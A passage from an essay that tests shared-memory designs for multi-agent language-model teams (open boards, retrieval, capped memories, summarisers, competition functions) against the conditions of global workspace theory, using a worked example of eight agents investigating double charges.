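To fix the problem for single agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest splitting the stream into separate modules and putting a "competition function" between them and the workspace. In their example, the function lets through 50 items at a time. Ten places go to the most salient perceptions, and beliefs, desires and plans compete for the other 40 on importance, relevance and recency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the change would be technically trivial. A board could use a similar function, which would have to run before the program adds a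 message.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, take a more favourable view of shared memory. They summarise the global workspace indicator as a limited-capacity workspace with global broadcast. For a language model on its own they call the matter debated. They rate agentic systems as "closer", because a shared memory buffer feeds the modules for perception, planning and action, and they add that memory shared between agents can act as a workspace. They say that these ratings are themselves debated.

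A shared buffer resembles the workspace in global workspace theory in that it makes the same contents available to several processes. The theory's workspace also has limited capacity, which a buffer doesn't acquire by being shared. People who design systems from the theory tend to add this limit on purpose. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* lists competition for access among the explicit components of such designs, and in the architecture in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, only one winning thought per cycle joins the short-term memory.

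People who design boards to get work done have no such reason, and they may see a bottleneck as a fault. In *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of how agents communicate, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that blackboard systems need robust mechanisms "to prevent bottlenecks". They probably mean congestion from too many agents relying on one central store, not selection between messages. Still, a designer who follows this advice will try to keep messages flowing in.

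### The argument from narrow outputs

A good defence of the open board is that the agents already act as the bottleneck. Suppose each of the eight agents takes in 200,000 tokens of logs, code and instructions in a round and posts a finding of 500. The team then takes in 1.6 million tokens and posts 4,000, or 0.25%. On this view, the board meets Butlin and colleagues' condition that a workspace have a smaller capacity than all the modules together.

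Agents also select what to post. The agent that checks server settings may find twenty oddities but have room to report only two, so the oddities compete for space and the agent chooses among them based on their content. It has just read the board, so its choice can depend on what the team already knows. This comes close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition that both the modules and the state of the workspace influence what gets in.

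But each of these eight contests includes only one agent's material. The slow clock competes with the other oddities in the server settings, but never with anything from the payment logs. If findings competed for places on the board, adding a ninth agent would make it harder for the other eight agents' findings to get in. An open board accepts the ninth agent's finding along with the rest, so their chances don't change.

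Modules in the brain also narrow information down. The visual system reduces an enormous amount of detail to a few guesses about what is there, but in the theory those guesses still compete with the output of other modules. So if the narrowing inside an agent counts as the bottleneck, the team lacks the later competition that the theory was meant to describe.

Messages on an open board can affect one another. An agent that reads about a failed payment on the board may leave it out of its own finding and report something else. This is the closest that an open board comes to rivalry, and it probably happens a lot. But it depends on the second agent choosing not to repeat the report, since the board would accept both messages.

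The defence also gets weaker on capacity over time. Every round adds all eight findings, so after 50 rounds the board holds 400 findings, or 200,000 tokens, an eighth of what the team can take in at once. After 400 rounds it would hold 1.6 million tokens, as much as all eight agents' windows combined. The board would then no longer meet even Butlin and colleagues' relative limit, although each round's contribution would be as narrow as before.

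### Scoring the open board

| Condition | Open board | Open board with a cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | No. Every finding gets in and none has to leave. | No. The cleaner has no limit to enforce. |
| Rivalry | No | Only between messages that repeat each other |
| Selection by content | No | Yes, after entry |
| Common outcome | Only trivially. All agents share one board, but nothing has been selected. | Yes. A deleted message is gone for everyone. |
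| Displacement | No | In part. A new message can make an old one redundant. |

The common outcome in the table assumes that every agent reads the whole board, which depends on how much an agent can read.

The cleaner selects messages by content for the whole team. It does this after the messages are posted, but Baars's popularity contest can also run in that order. If six of the eight agents report the same failed payment, a good cleaner keeps the clearest report and deletes the other five. The six reports competed for a place on the board, and if the clearest came last, it displaced the earlier ones.

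Most findings don't repeat each other, though. If the board holds 400 different findings and all are useful, the cleaner should delete none. Like the arbiter that admits everything above a pass mark, it judges whether each message is worth having at all, so a strong new finding about the payment logs doesn't make it more likely to delete a weak old one about the checkout page. In the second round, when nobody is asking about clocks, the cleaner might decide that the report of the slow clock is useless and delete it. The team would lose the finding that mattered most, even though the board had room for it.

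## What context windows limit

The context window limits only how much of the board the program can copy in for an agent to read. An agent can add to a board that is longer than the window, but the program can't copy in all of it.

So a context window can make findings compete for space in what an agent reads, but it never keeps them off the board. The way the program chooses what to copy determines whether findings compete and whether the same ones win for every agent.

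### Three ways to fill a window

The simplest program copies the whole board into every agent's context. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, includes a shared memory that works this way. Each agent condenses what it has seen into notes in a single store, and the program appends the whole store to each context. The store lasts only one run, so it has little time to grow. In the shop's team, copying the whole board works until the seventh round, when the board outgrows the 20,000 tokens each agent can spare for it.

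Programs differ in how they handle input that exceeds the window. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that systems cut or ignore the earliest part of an overlong input, and that people using a chat interface may not notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes code for an agent that divides up its window, with half for the conversation so far, a fifth for memory, and a tenth each for instructions, tools and a reserve. With the 128,000-token window in the example, memory gets 25,600 tokens, close to the shop team's 20,000. When the conversation outgrows its half, the program deletes the oldest messages, except for the user's original request.

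In a team that treats its board this way, each agent reads only the 40 findings from the last five rounds, so the report of the slow clock, posted in the second round, drops out of view at the start of the eighth.

A third method is retrieval, in which the program scores everything in the store and copies only the top entries. The best-known scoring rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues introduced Smallville. They found that a summary of everything a character had experienced gave bland answers. Isabella, who runs the café, was asked what she was passionate about, and from a summary she talked about event planning and cleanliness. With retrieval, she talked about making people feel welcome. The score for each memory is a weighted sum:

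score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about 138 hours.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the memory when the program stores it. Cleaning a room got 2 and asking someone out on a date got 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to a query, which describes the agent's current situation. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists.

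The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1. The program then copies the highest-scoring memories that fit into the context window.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent teams, differs slightly, describing the most common baseline as ranking entries by relevance alone, with other systems adding further factors. In both accounts, entries compete for a limited number of places.

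Suppose that after 50 rounds the report of the slow clock has a recency of almost 0 and an importance of 0.3. When one agent searches for failed card payments, the report's relevance is 0.2, so it scores 0.5. When another agent searches for payments with impossible times, its relevance is 0.9, so it scores 1.2. If a finding needs a score of 1 to make the top 40 in both searches, only the second agent reads about the clock.

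### Eight searches of one board

Roitman writes down what an agent in a team reads when it has both a private memory and access to a shared one:

contextᵢ(t) = R(Mᵢ, qᵢ) ∪ R(M_shared, qᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is agent i's private memory, M_shared is the memory all agents share, qᵢ is agent i's query at time t, R is the retrieval function, and ∪ combines the two sets of results. Each agent searches the shared memory with its own query, so agents can retrieve different entries from it.

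*CoMem* (2026) describes a system in which each agent searches its private memory and the collective memory in parallel. In the collective memory, it also groups similar candidates and keeps the most representative one from each group. Six reports of the same failed payment would then take up one place instead of six.

After 50 rounds, the shop team's board holds 400 findings, and each agent can read 40. Suppose first that each agent picks its 40 at random, independently of the others. Each agent then has a one in ten chance of reading any given finding, so two agents share 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 findings on average. The chance that all eight agents miss a given finding is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. On average, then, nobody reads about 172 of the findings, and at least one agent reads each of the other 228. The average number of findings that all eight agents read is 400 × 0.1⁸, or 0.000004.

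Searches overlap more than this, because part of the score, such as a finding's importance, is the same in all eight searches. Suppose these shared factors determine 20 of each agent's 40 places and the other 20 are still random. The table compares this case with the others.

| How each agent gets its 40 findings | Findings two agents share | Findings at least one agent reads | Findings all eight agents read |
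|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random choice | 4 | 228 | Practically none |
| Half by common factors, half at random | 21 | 153 | 20 |
| The newest 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One search for the whole team | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If all the agents read the newest 40 findings, they see the same ones, chosen only by age. Each new finding pushes out an old one, so there is scarcity, rivalry and a kind of displacement. But a trivial finding from the last round takes precedence over a crucial one from the second round, so this doesn't meet the condition of selection by content.

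Park and colleagues designed their recency score for private memories, but it could also link the agents' searches. It measures the time since a memory was last retrieved, not since it was written. If a shared store kept a single last-retrieval time for each finding, one agent's retrieval would raise the finding's score for the other seven. Findings useful to several agents would stay near the top, much as support from many modules keeps a message in Baars's workspace.

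### A bottleneck "of sorts"

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe retrieval as an information bottleneck "of sorts", which is about right for a single agent but overstates the resemblance for a team. In global workspace theory, information is selected before it is broadcast, whereas with retrieval the program stores everything and each reader selects from it later.

It doesn't matter that losing findings stay on disk, because a content that loses the competition in the brain can presumably also remain in its module and compete again. It matters more whether the competition has a single result. In a single agent, each search produces one list, which goes to the language model that does all of the agent's thinking. Even this unity is partial. When a Smallville character reflects on its day, the program has the model pose three questions about recent events and searches the memory separately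 for each. But in a team, eight searches can run at once, each with its own winners, and winning a place in one agent's window doesn't reduce a finding's chances of entering another's.

A defender of retrieval could reply that the workspace is whatever the program loads into every agent's window, rather than the board. Writing a finding to the board would then make it a candidate, and it would enter the workspace only when it reached every window.

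This definition is reasonable, and it works if the program runs one search for the team and copies the results into all eight windows. The program could build the query from the findings the agents already share, so that the workspace's current contents affect what enters next. If it repeats the search every round, a strong new finding can push out a weaker old one. With 400 findings and 40 places, such a team would meet all five conditions, even though its board accepts everything. The agents could still keep private material in the rest of their windows.

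The definition doesn't help when each agent uses its own query. In the random case, no finding appears in every window. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require only that the workspace broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules, but even if five agents out of eight were enough, on average fewer than one finding in the store would reach that many. Where common factors settle half the places, the shared findings could be called a small workspace, but importance ratings fixed at the time of writing can't reflect what the team has learned since.

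*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that agents sharing a memory can differ in what they are allowed to see and how much they can reason over. If seven agents have room for 40 findings and the eighth has room for ten, at most ten findings can reach all eight.

A designer may not want every agent to read the same findings. Eight agents with the same reading list cover 40 findings between them, while eight that choose independently cover 228. Suppose the team can solve the problem only if one agent reads both the report of the slow clock and the list of payments with impossible times. If the agents choose independently at random, the chance that at least one reads both is about 8%. If all eight read the same random 40, it is about 1%. A good common search would do far better than chance, but it would have to identify the two findings as related, and if it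 missed one, all eight agents would miss it.

### How accuracy falls as windows fill

The calculations above assume that an agent can use any finding that fits in its window. This is doubtful because models often get worse as their input grows, a problem researchers call context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes a window's hard limit from its "effective context window", the length beyond which a model's reasoning is no longer good enough, and describes the effective window as often much smaller.

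*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 tokens of context and again with 128,000. The median model was 10.4 percentage points less accurate with 128,000. The loss varied a lot, even between related models. GLM 4.5 Air fell from about 92% to 72%, while GLM 4.6 lost only about seven points. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't mention.

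Other tests found little or no loss. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of abstract puzzles with unrelated ones. When the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither drop was statistically significant. The test didn't measure any loss below 99,000 tokens. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) looked for the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook information far from both ends of a long text. On questions with one exact answer, it found no such effect up to 97.5% of the context window of Anthropic's Claude.

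One explanation for the mixed results is that a text's length matters less than its content. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete a sentence giving the river's code. Liu varied the surrounding material while keeping the text's length and the statement's position fixed.

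Four of the five models stayed at 97% accuracy or better when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from the statements that contradicted the right answer, rather than those about the codes of other things.

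Du and colleagues concluded in 2025 that length alone is harmful, because models did worse even when the extra text was hidden from them and only the gap it left remained. Liu repeated the procedure in the retrieval task and found that hiding the filler lowered scores by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower them. The gap itself seems to cause the drop, perhaps because such gaps never occur in training. Length can still be harmful, however. On a set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 59% to 36% when Liu added about 4,000 tokens of blank space.

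Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, had already found a similar effect in a wider range of models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 items, like a patient's log in which the blood pressure keeps changing, and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of old values, even when Wang and Sun held the length of the input constant. Most errors were values that a later update had replaced. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values hardly helped. Larger models resisted interference better, but the size of a model's context window made no significant difference.

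### Interference as a softer competition

Liu explains the interference by the way language models weigh text. Most use a rule called softmax attention, in which the weights of all the pieces of text add up to 1. The share that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s\* is a score for how well the evidence matches what the model is looking for, and each sⱼ is the score of another piece of text. Suppose the evidence contributes 90 to the sum, and a thousand irrelevant pieces contribute 0.01 each, or 10 in total. The evidence gets 90% of the weight. One rival that matches equally well brings its share down to 90/190, or 47%, and three rivals bring it down to 24%.

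Liu measured this share in more than 126,000 trials. It accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, losses stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention directly. The task is also artificial, and no model tested has more than three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

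Statements in a context window compete in a fairly literal sense. Their shares of attention have to add up to 1, so one statement can gain attention only if others lose it, and the outcome depends on their content. This competition would also affect the shop's team directly, because an open board can hold contradictory findings. An agent might have little trouble with forty findings about forty different things, but five incompatible reports about one server's clock could leave it unable to use the right one.

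But competition inside a context window is a poor substitute for competition to enter a workspace. All the rivals are already in the window, and the losers stay there with reduced weight. A strong newcomer doesn't reliably displace an older statement either, and Wang and Sun's models returned out-of-date values. In a workspace, the winner benefits because its rivals are suppressed, but in a context window, several well-matched rivals can leave the model with no clear winner. The sudden collapse that Liu observed looks a little like ignition in reverse, because past a threshold the model loses the evidence instead of picking it up.

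Findings also compete separately inside each agent. Even if the program gave all eight agents the same 40 findings, their different instructions and private material could lead them to give weight to different ones. Agents need to read the same findings to reach a common outcome, but reading them doesn't guarantee that every agent will use the same ones.

### Whether a million tokens is narrow

Context windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to between 128,000 and a million in some of the latest models, according to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026). *LLMs in Qualitative Research* gives a range from 32,000 tokens to claims of several million.

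Suppose each agent in the shop's team had a window of a million tokens and needed 200,000 for its own logs, code and instructions. The remaining 800,000 tokens would have room for 1,600 shared findings. At eight findings a round, the agents could read everything on the board for the first 200 rounds. If they found the cause of the double charges before then, no finding would have had to compete for a place.

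The team can still meet Butlin and colleagues' relative limit, because the agents' private material would total 1.6 million tokens, twice the size of the shared space. But nothing has to be left out of the shared space until the agents offer more than it holds. They could easily do so by sharing their work in more detail. If each agent posted 50,000 tokens of logs and reasoning per round, the team would fill the 800,000 tokens in two rounds.

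A million tokens is therefore a tight limit for a team that shares everything it reads, but it leaves plenty of room for a team that shares short findings. It holds far more than the few items Baars had in mind or the single representation Dehaene and Naccache describe. Interference may set a lower practical limit, but that limit depends on how many statements conflict, so it can't be worked out from the size of the window. A larger window also does not make agents read the same things. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* likewise argues that a longer context does not by itself keep agents synchronised.

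## Size limits and summaries in shared memory

A designer who wants findings to compete before the agents' context windows fill up can limit the size of the shared memory and have the program copy all of it into every agent's window. All the agents then read the same contents, and a new finding may need space that an old one occupies. Whether the two compete for that space depends on what the program does when the memory is full.

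### Memories with a fixed size

Letta, a platform for building agents, provides a memory of this kind. Its documentation page *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes a memory block as a labelled section of the context window with a size limit in characters. The block is always in the window, so the agent never has to search for it. Letta also displays how many characters the block contains and how many it can hold. Agents have tools for adding text to a block, replacing a passage or rewriting the whole block.

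A developer can attach one block to several agents. In one example in the documentation, two agents share a block of 4,000 characters. At four characters per token, that is about 1,000 tokens, enough for two of the shop team's findings. According to Letta's *Shared memory*, when one agent updates a shared block, the others see the change immediately. A shared block therefore broadcasts updates like an open board, but unlike an open board it has a size limit.

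Claude Code, a coding agent, has a larger memory with a similar cap. Anthropic's documentation says the agent keeps notes on each project in a folder, with an index file called MEMORY.md. At the start of each session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Twenty-five kilobytes of plain English is roughly 6,000 tokens, or twelve findings. Longer notes go into separate files, which the agent opens when it needs them.

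Sessions working on the same code repository on the same machine can share these notes and their index, even from separate working copies. The helper agents that a session starts don't normally receive them.

### When the memory is full

Suppose the shop's team has a shared memory of 5,000 tokens, enough for ten findings. The eight findings from the first round fit. The second round produces eight more, including the report of the slow clock, but there is room for only two.

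The program could refuse any write that doesn't fit. The first two findings to arrive would take the free places, and the other six would stay out until someone deleted something. When agents can't see an update, Letta advises checking that it didn't exceed the character limit, which suggests that its blocks work this way. An agent that wants to write to a full block has to choose what to remove. It can compare its finding with those in the block, but not with those that other agents are about to offer.

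Claude Code accepts a write that puts the index over its size limit, but later sessions load only the part within the limit. The program checks the file's size after each write to the index. If the file is near the limit, the program reminds the agent to keep one line per entry, move detail into other files, and merge or drop stale entries. If the file is over the limit, the program returns an error telling the agent to rewrite it. Until the agent does so, what later sessions read depends on position in the file, so an important entry on line 201 is left out while a trivial one on line 12 is loaded. If the agent adds new entries at the bottom, the newest entries are left out.

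Eviction, which removes old items to make room for new ones, is a third possibility. If the program always evicts the oldest finding, then after the second round the memory holds all eight findings from that round and the last two from the first. The report of the slow clock survives the third round only if it was one of the last two findings to arrive in the second, and it is gone by the end of the fourth.

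*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment on the effects of this kind of forgetting. An agent organised between two and twenty meetings at once, with all the messages arriving in one stream. When it discarded messages by age, it could keep part of a conversation but lose the earlier replies that had ruled out certain times. Under two rules that kept memory to the same size, the agent proposed times that people had already rejected at rates of 80% and 58%, compared with about 11% when it had the whole history. With only two meetings to organise, all the memory rules did about equally well. A team's shared memory is more like the case with many meetings, since it mixes messages from several lines of work.

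Evicting the finding with the lowest score comes much closer to Baars's contest. In a round that begins with a full memory, eighteen findings compete for ten places. Whether the report of the slow clock stays depends on how its score compares with those of the other seventeen, whichever agents they came from.

The scores can't be permanent, though. After 50 rounds, a memory with permanent scores would hold the ten highest-scoring findings out of 400. Some might describe faults the shop had already repaired, yet they would still keep newer findings out. Regular rescoring, as in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's refresh function, would prevent this.

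More fundamentally, the program has to evict findings before anyone knows which ones the team will need. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) contrasts this with retrieval, which runs when an agent already has a query. In the second round, the report about the slow clock is unrelated to anything else on the board, so a sensible scoring rule could evict it. If the list of payments with impossible times arrives in the fifth round, a search of a complete archive could still find the report, but an agent reading the capped memory could not. The same paper describes a small learned scoring rule that predicts, without seeing the later query, which pieces of text will matter. On agent tasks, it achieved 93% of the success rate of keeping the entire history, so the problem is not always serious.

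Developers can also avoid competition for entry. When a block is full, Letta first suggests raising its limit, to 10,000 characters in its example. Its other suggestions are to move old content to a separate block or to have an agent summarise the contents periodically.

### Keeping ten findings or condensing eighteen

A summary can make room without excluding any findings. If a 5,000-token memory holds ten findings of 500 tokens each and eight more of the same size arrive, eviction has to exclude eight of the eighteen. A summariser can keep all eighteen by compressing each to about 278 tokens (5,000 / 18).

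If the summariser keeps doing this, the space for each finding after n more rounds is

tokens per finding = 5,000 / (10 + 8n)

The space for each finding is 192 tokens after two rounds and 56 after ten. After 50 rounds, the memory holds 410 findings at about 12 tokens each. That is just about enough for "One server's clock is ninety seconds slow", without the server's name or any evidence.

The findings compete here for detail, because each token given to one is unavailable to the others, but none of them is ever shut out. On Dehaene and Naccache's all-or-none view, this is the wrong kind of competition. It is easier to reconcile with Dennett's view, since a finding that shrinks until hardly any agent uses it could count as having lost its fame.

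A summariser produces something like the compact representations that Butlin and colleagues expect from a narrow workspace. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat making the contents coherent as a separate condition from competition for entry, so a team whose summariser reconciled the findings well could still lack that competition.

### The compression step in Global Workspace Agents

Wenlong Shang's Global Workspace Agents, the architecture described in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, combine a contest with compression. The short-term working memory, which gains one winning thought per cycle, would grow without limit if the program only added to it, so Shang sets a threshold of θ tokens and has the program check it in every cycle:

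1. After the arbiter has chosen the winning thought, the program counts the tokens in the working memory.
2. If there are more than θ, it converts the record into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and stores them in a long-term archive.
3. It writes a dense summary of the working memory, which overwrites the original.
4. It adds the new winning thought in full.

The program adds the winning thought after it checks the memory's length against the threshold θ. The newest thought therefore stays out of the summary until the memory next passes θ, while the program condenses all the earlier winners together. The length of the record triggers the summary, regardless of the quality of the thoughts. Adding the winning thought can also take the memory back over θ, so θ is not a strict limit on its size.

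At the start of each cycle, one agent searches the archive and shows the results to the others. If the search finds a detail from an old thought that the summary left out, that detail can return without winning another contest.

The summariser in Shang's algorithm receives only the working memory. Shang keeps the system's long-term objectives in a separate text, which the program adds to every cycle to guard against drift. A user's message also stays separate until the system has answered it. So if the system thinks about a question for many cycles and the memory overflows, the summariser condenses the thoughts without seeing the question, although it could probably guess the question from them. Shang gives instructions for the system's five agents but none for the summariser, and an implementer could easily give it the objectives and the question.

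Shang says that this two-layer memory "guarantees" a coherent internal narrative. The paper reports no experiments, and measurements of summaries in other systems make the guarantee look doubtful.

### When a summariser works as attention

In practice, summarisers rarely divide the space evenly. They condense some findings, merge others and leave some out, so they select to some extent. Butlin and colleagues want an attention mechanism to do the selecting, and a summariser could count as one if its choices depend on what the team is trying to do.

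*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what a summary retains depends on the summariser's judgement of salience at that moment, which may not match what the agent needs later. It adds that nobody can detect the errors from the summary alone. *KVMem* (2026) explains why no summariser can avoid the problem completely. If C is the function that turns a history into a summary, and C loses information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary:

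C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose in one history a server's clock is slow, and in the other every clock is right. A summariser looking for payment errors might reduce both to "server settings checked, no payment errors found". If an agent later asks whether any of the timestamps could be wrong, it cannot tell from the summary which history it is in.

Giving the summariser the team's goal makes it more like attention, but not necessarily safer. A summariser told that the team is investigating double charges has more reason to drop the slow clock in the second round than one that shortens everything equally. People counting passes miss the gorilla for much the same reason. The goal helps most once the memory also contains the list of impossible times, because the list shows why the clock matters.

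*Learning to Share* (2026) describes a shared memory for parallel teams of agents that takes the goal into account without using a summariser. After each step, a small trained model, the controller, receives the task, the labels of the entries already in the memory, and the new result, and decides whether to store or discard that result. It uses both the goal and the current state of the memory, which is more than many summarisers do. But it decides on each result in turn, with no fixed number of places to fill. An earlier entry can keep a later one out by making it redundant, but two good results on different subjects needn't compete.

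### What summaries lose

Most measurements come from single agents, whose programs replace a long history with a summary when it nears the window's limit, a process engineers call compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three trial runs. The researchers stopped a successful run partway through, had one of twelve models condense the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with the worst model's summaries to 68.5% with those by Claude Opus 5, the best.

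The summaries probably didn't cause every failure. An agent that has completed a task three times may still fail on the fourth, and the agent had only as many actions left as the successful run had used. The gap between the best and worst summarisers is firmer evidence that summaries affect failures, because only the summary differed.

The losses also depended on whether the information existed anywhere else. On web-search tasks, the success rate fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. An agent that writes code leaves its progress in the files, and in 71.9% of the late coding cases it could finish without the history or a summary. The shop's team is closer to the search tasks because it mostly produces evidence, and a finding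 that drops out of the shared memory may not exist anywhere another agent will look.

Chen and colleagues distinguish information that a summary omits from information that it distorts. After omissions, agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, they were more likely to stop early with a wrong result. Eviction can't distort a finding, because it either keeps the finding as the agent wrote it or removes it. In a shared memory, a distortion would also spread to other agents. If one agent suspects the payment software of retrying too often and the summary calls this the cause, all eight agents read that the cause has been found.

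*Facts as First Class Objects* describes how summaries tend to lose exact numbers, unusual cases and exceptions to general rules first. A summary can keep the statement that a drug acts on several related enzymes but lose the measurements that show which of them it affects most. For the shop's team, a summary such as "some server settings need attention" would lose the same kind of detail.

Summaries can also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the last, and nothing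 restores a dropped rule. According to *Context Compaction Theory*, summaries are built this way because going back to the full history would mean condensing all of it again for every query.

Part of the rise may reflect which models were still running after so many summaries, since some omitted far more rules than others. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. Salle and colleagues also checked 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test by Zhiqi Wang and colleagues in which only about 17% of such constraints survived, but that test used mostly smaller open models and simulated the compaction.

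These losses often had little effect on the final scores. For the two models with million-token windows that Salle and colleagues could assess, performance hardly changed when summaries were more frequent. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers. Salle and colleagues think the losses do little harm on these benchmarks because the goal is fixed and the agent can reread its work from disk. One remedy is to keep information that must not be lost outside the text that the model condenses. Anthropic's Claude Code does this with a project's main instruction file, which it reloads from disk after every compaction.

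A memory can suddenly lose most of its content when a model rewrites all of it at every step. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed an agent that was collecting strategies for using everyday software such as email. At step 60 its memory contained 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent managed with no collected strategies. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case study of one method, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. There is some reason to expect others, because *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries became less stable as the context grew.

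Zhang and colleagues solve this by storing the memory as separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes small changes, and ordinary code merges them and removes duplicates. They want the memory to be long and detailed, with the agent judging what is relevant as it reads, which is nearly the opposite of a narrow workspace. But a program can evict one item without changing the others, and the counts could help determine which items to evict.

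### Scoring the capped memory

| Condition | Evict the oldest | Evict the lowest score | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Yes, once the memory is full | Yes, once the memory is full | Of tokens, but not necessarily of findings |
| Rivalry | Yes. Each new finding removes an old one. | Yes. A strong finding lowers the chances of all the others. | In part. Findings compete for detail, and some disappear. |
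| Selection by content | No | Yes, if the program also scores findings against what the memory already holds | Partly. It depends on what the summariser drops and what it knows. |
| Common outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, including any errors |
| Displacement | By newer findings, not stronger ones | Yes | Gradual. Old findings shrink and may vanish. |

The common outcome holds only if the program copies the whole memory into every agent's window. With that copying and regular rescoring, a small memory that evicts the lowest-scoring entry meets all five conditions with little more than a size limit and a scoring rule. Whether the memory keeps the right findings depends on how good the scoring rule is.

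A full Letta block falls between these columns. The agent that wants to write decides what to delete. It can base this choice on the contents, and the deletion applies to everyone who shares the block. But the agent judges only one new entry at a time, its own. For the eight new findings to compete with one another on equal terms, something would have to read all of them, along with the ten already in the memory, before any were added.

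## Voting and arbitration over what enters

A program can put new findings on equal terms by holding them until all have arrived. Agents submit these findings as proposals, and only the winners enter the shared memory. Designs differ mainly in how they choose the winners, which can be by a formula, a random draw, another agent's decision or a vote of the whole team.

### Fifty places

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a formula as the competition function for a single language agent. It fills 50 places from three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. The perception module scores each observation for salience, meaning how much it is likely to matter to the agent's later thinking, and the ten most salient get in. The program ranks the contents of the other two modules together by importance, relevance and recency, and the top 40 get in. The rest stay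 in their modules and can compete again the next time the function runs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want both the modules and the workspace to influence the contest. They rely on salience and importance for the modules' influence, and on relevance to the agent's current situation for the workspace's. But the function takes only the three modules as input, so the workspace affects the outcome only if the program uses it to describe the situation. In the shop's team, the report of the slow clock would score highly for relevance if that description mentioned the payments with impossible times, and a program could easily include them.

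The reserved places also mean that perceptions compete only with other perceptions, while beliefs and plans compete with each other. No belief or plan can take one of the ten places for perceptions, so an agent absorbed in its plans would still notice a fire.

The competition function controls what enters the workspace but removes nothing, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add the refresh function, in two versions. In one, the program rescores the workspace's existing contents and discards any that fall below a threshold, such as the median score of the 50 new items. All 50 new items enter whatever their scores, so if the median were 1.5, the program would discard an old item scoring 1.4 but admit a new one scoring 0.9. The workspace also has no fixed size in this version. If half of its old contents survived each refresh, it would settle at about 100 items.

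The other version is meant for readers who think the workspace needs a limited capacity. The program ranks newcomers alongside the existing contents and keeps the top 50, so an item leaves only when 50 others rank above it. The joint ranking also undoes the quota, because a perception has to outscore beliefs and plans to stay. The designer would first have to put salience and importance on a single scale.

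### A tournament with weighted coins

The Conscious Turing Machine, the formal model whose workspace holds one chunk of information at a time, chooses that chunk by a tournament. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, give their version of the machine about 16.8 million processors, which are its modules. Each processor sits at the end of a branch of a binary tree, and the workspace is at the root. In every round, each processor submits a chunk with a short message and a number for how important the message is. Neighbouring chunks meet in pairs. If their weights are a and b, a random draw picks the first with probability

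a / (a + b)

The winner moves up a level and takes the combined weight, a + b, into its next match. Its message stays the same.

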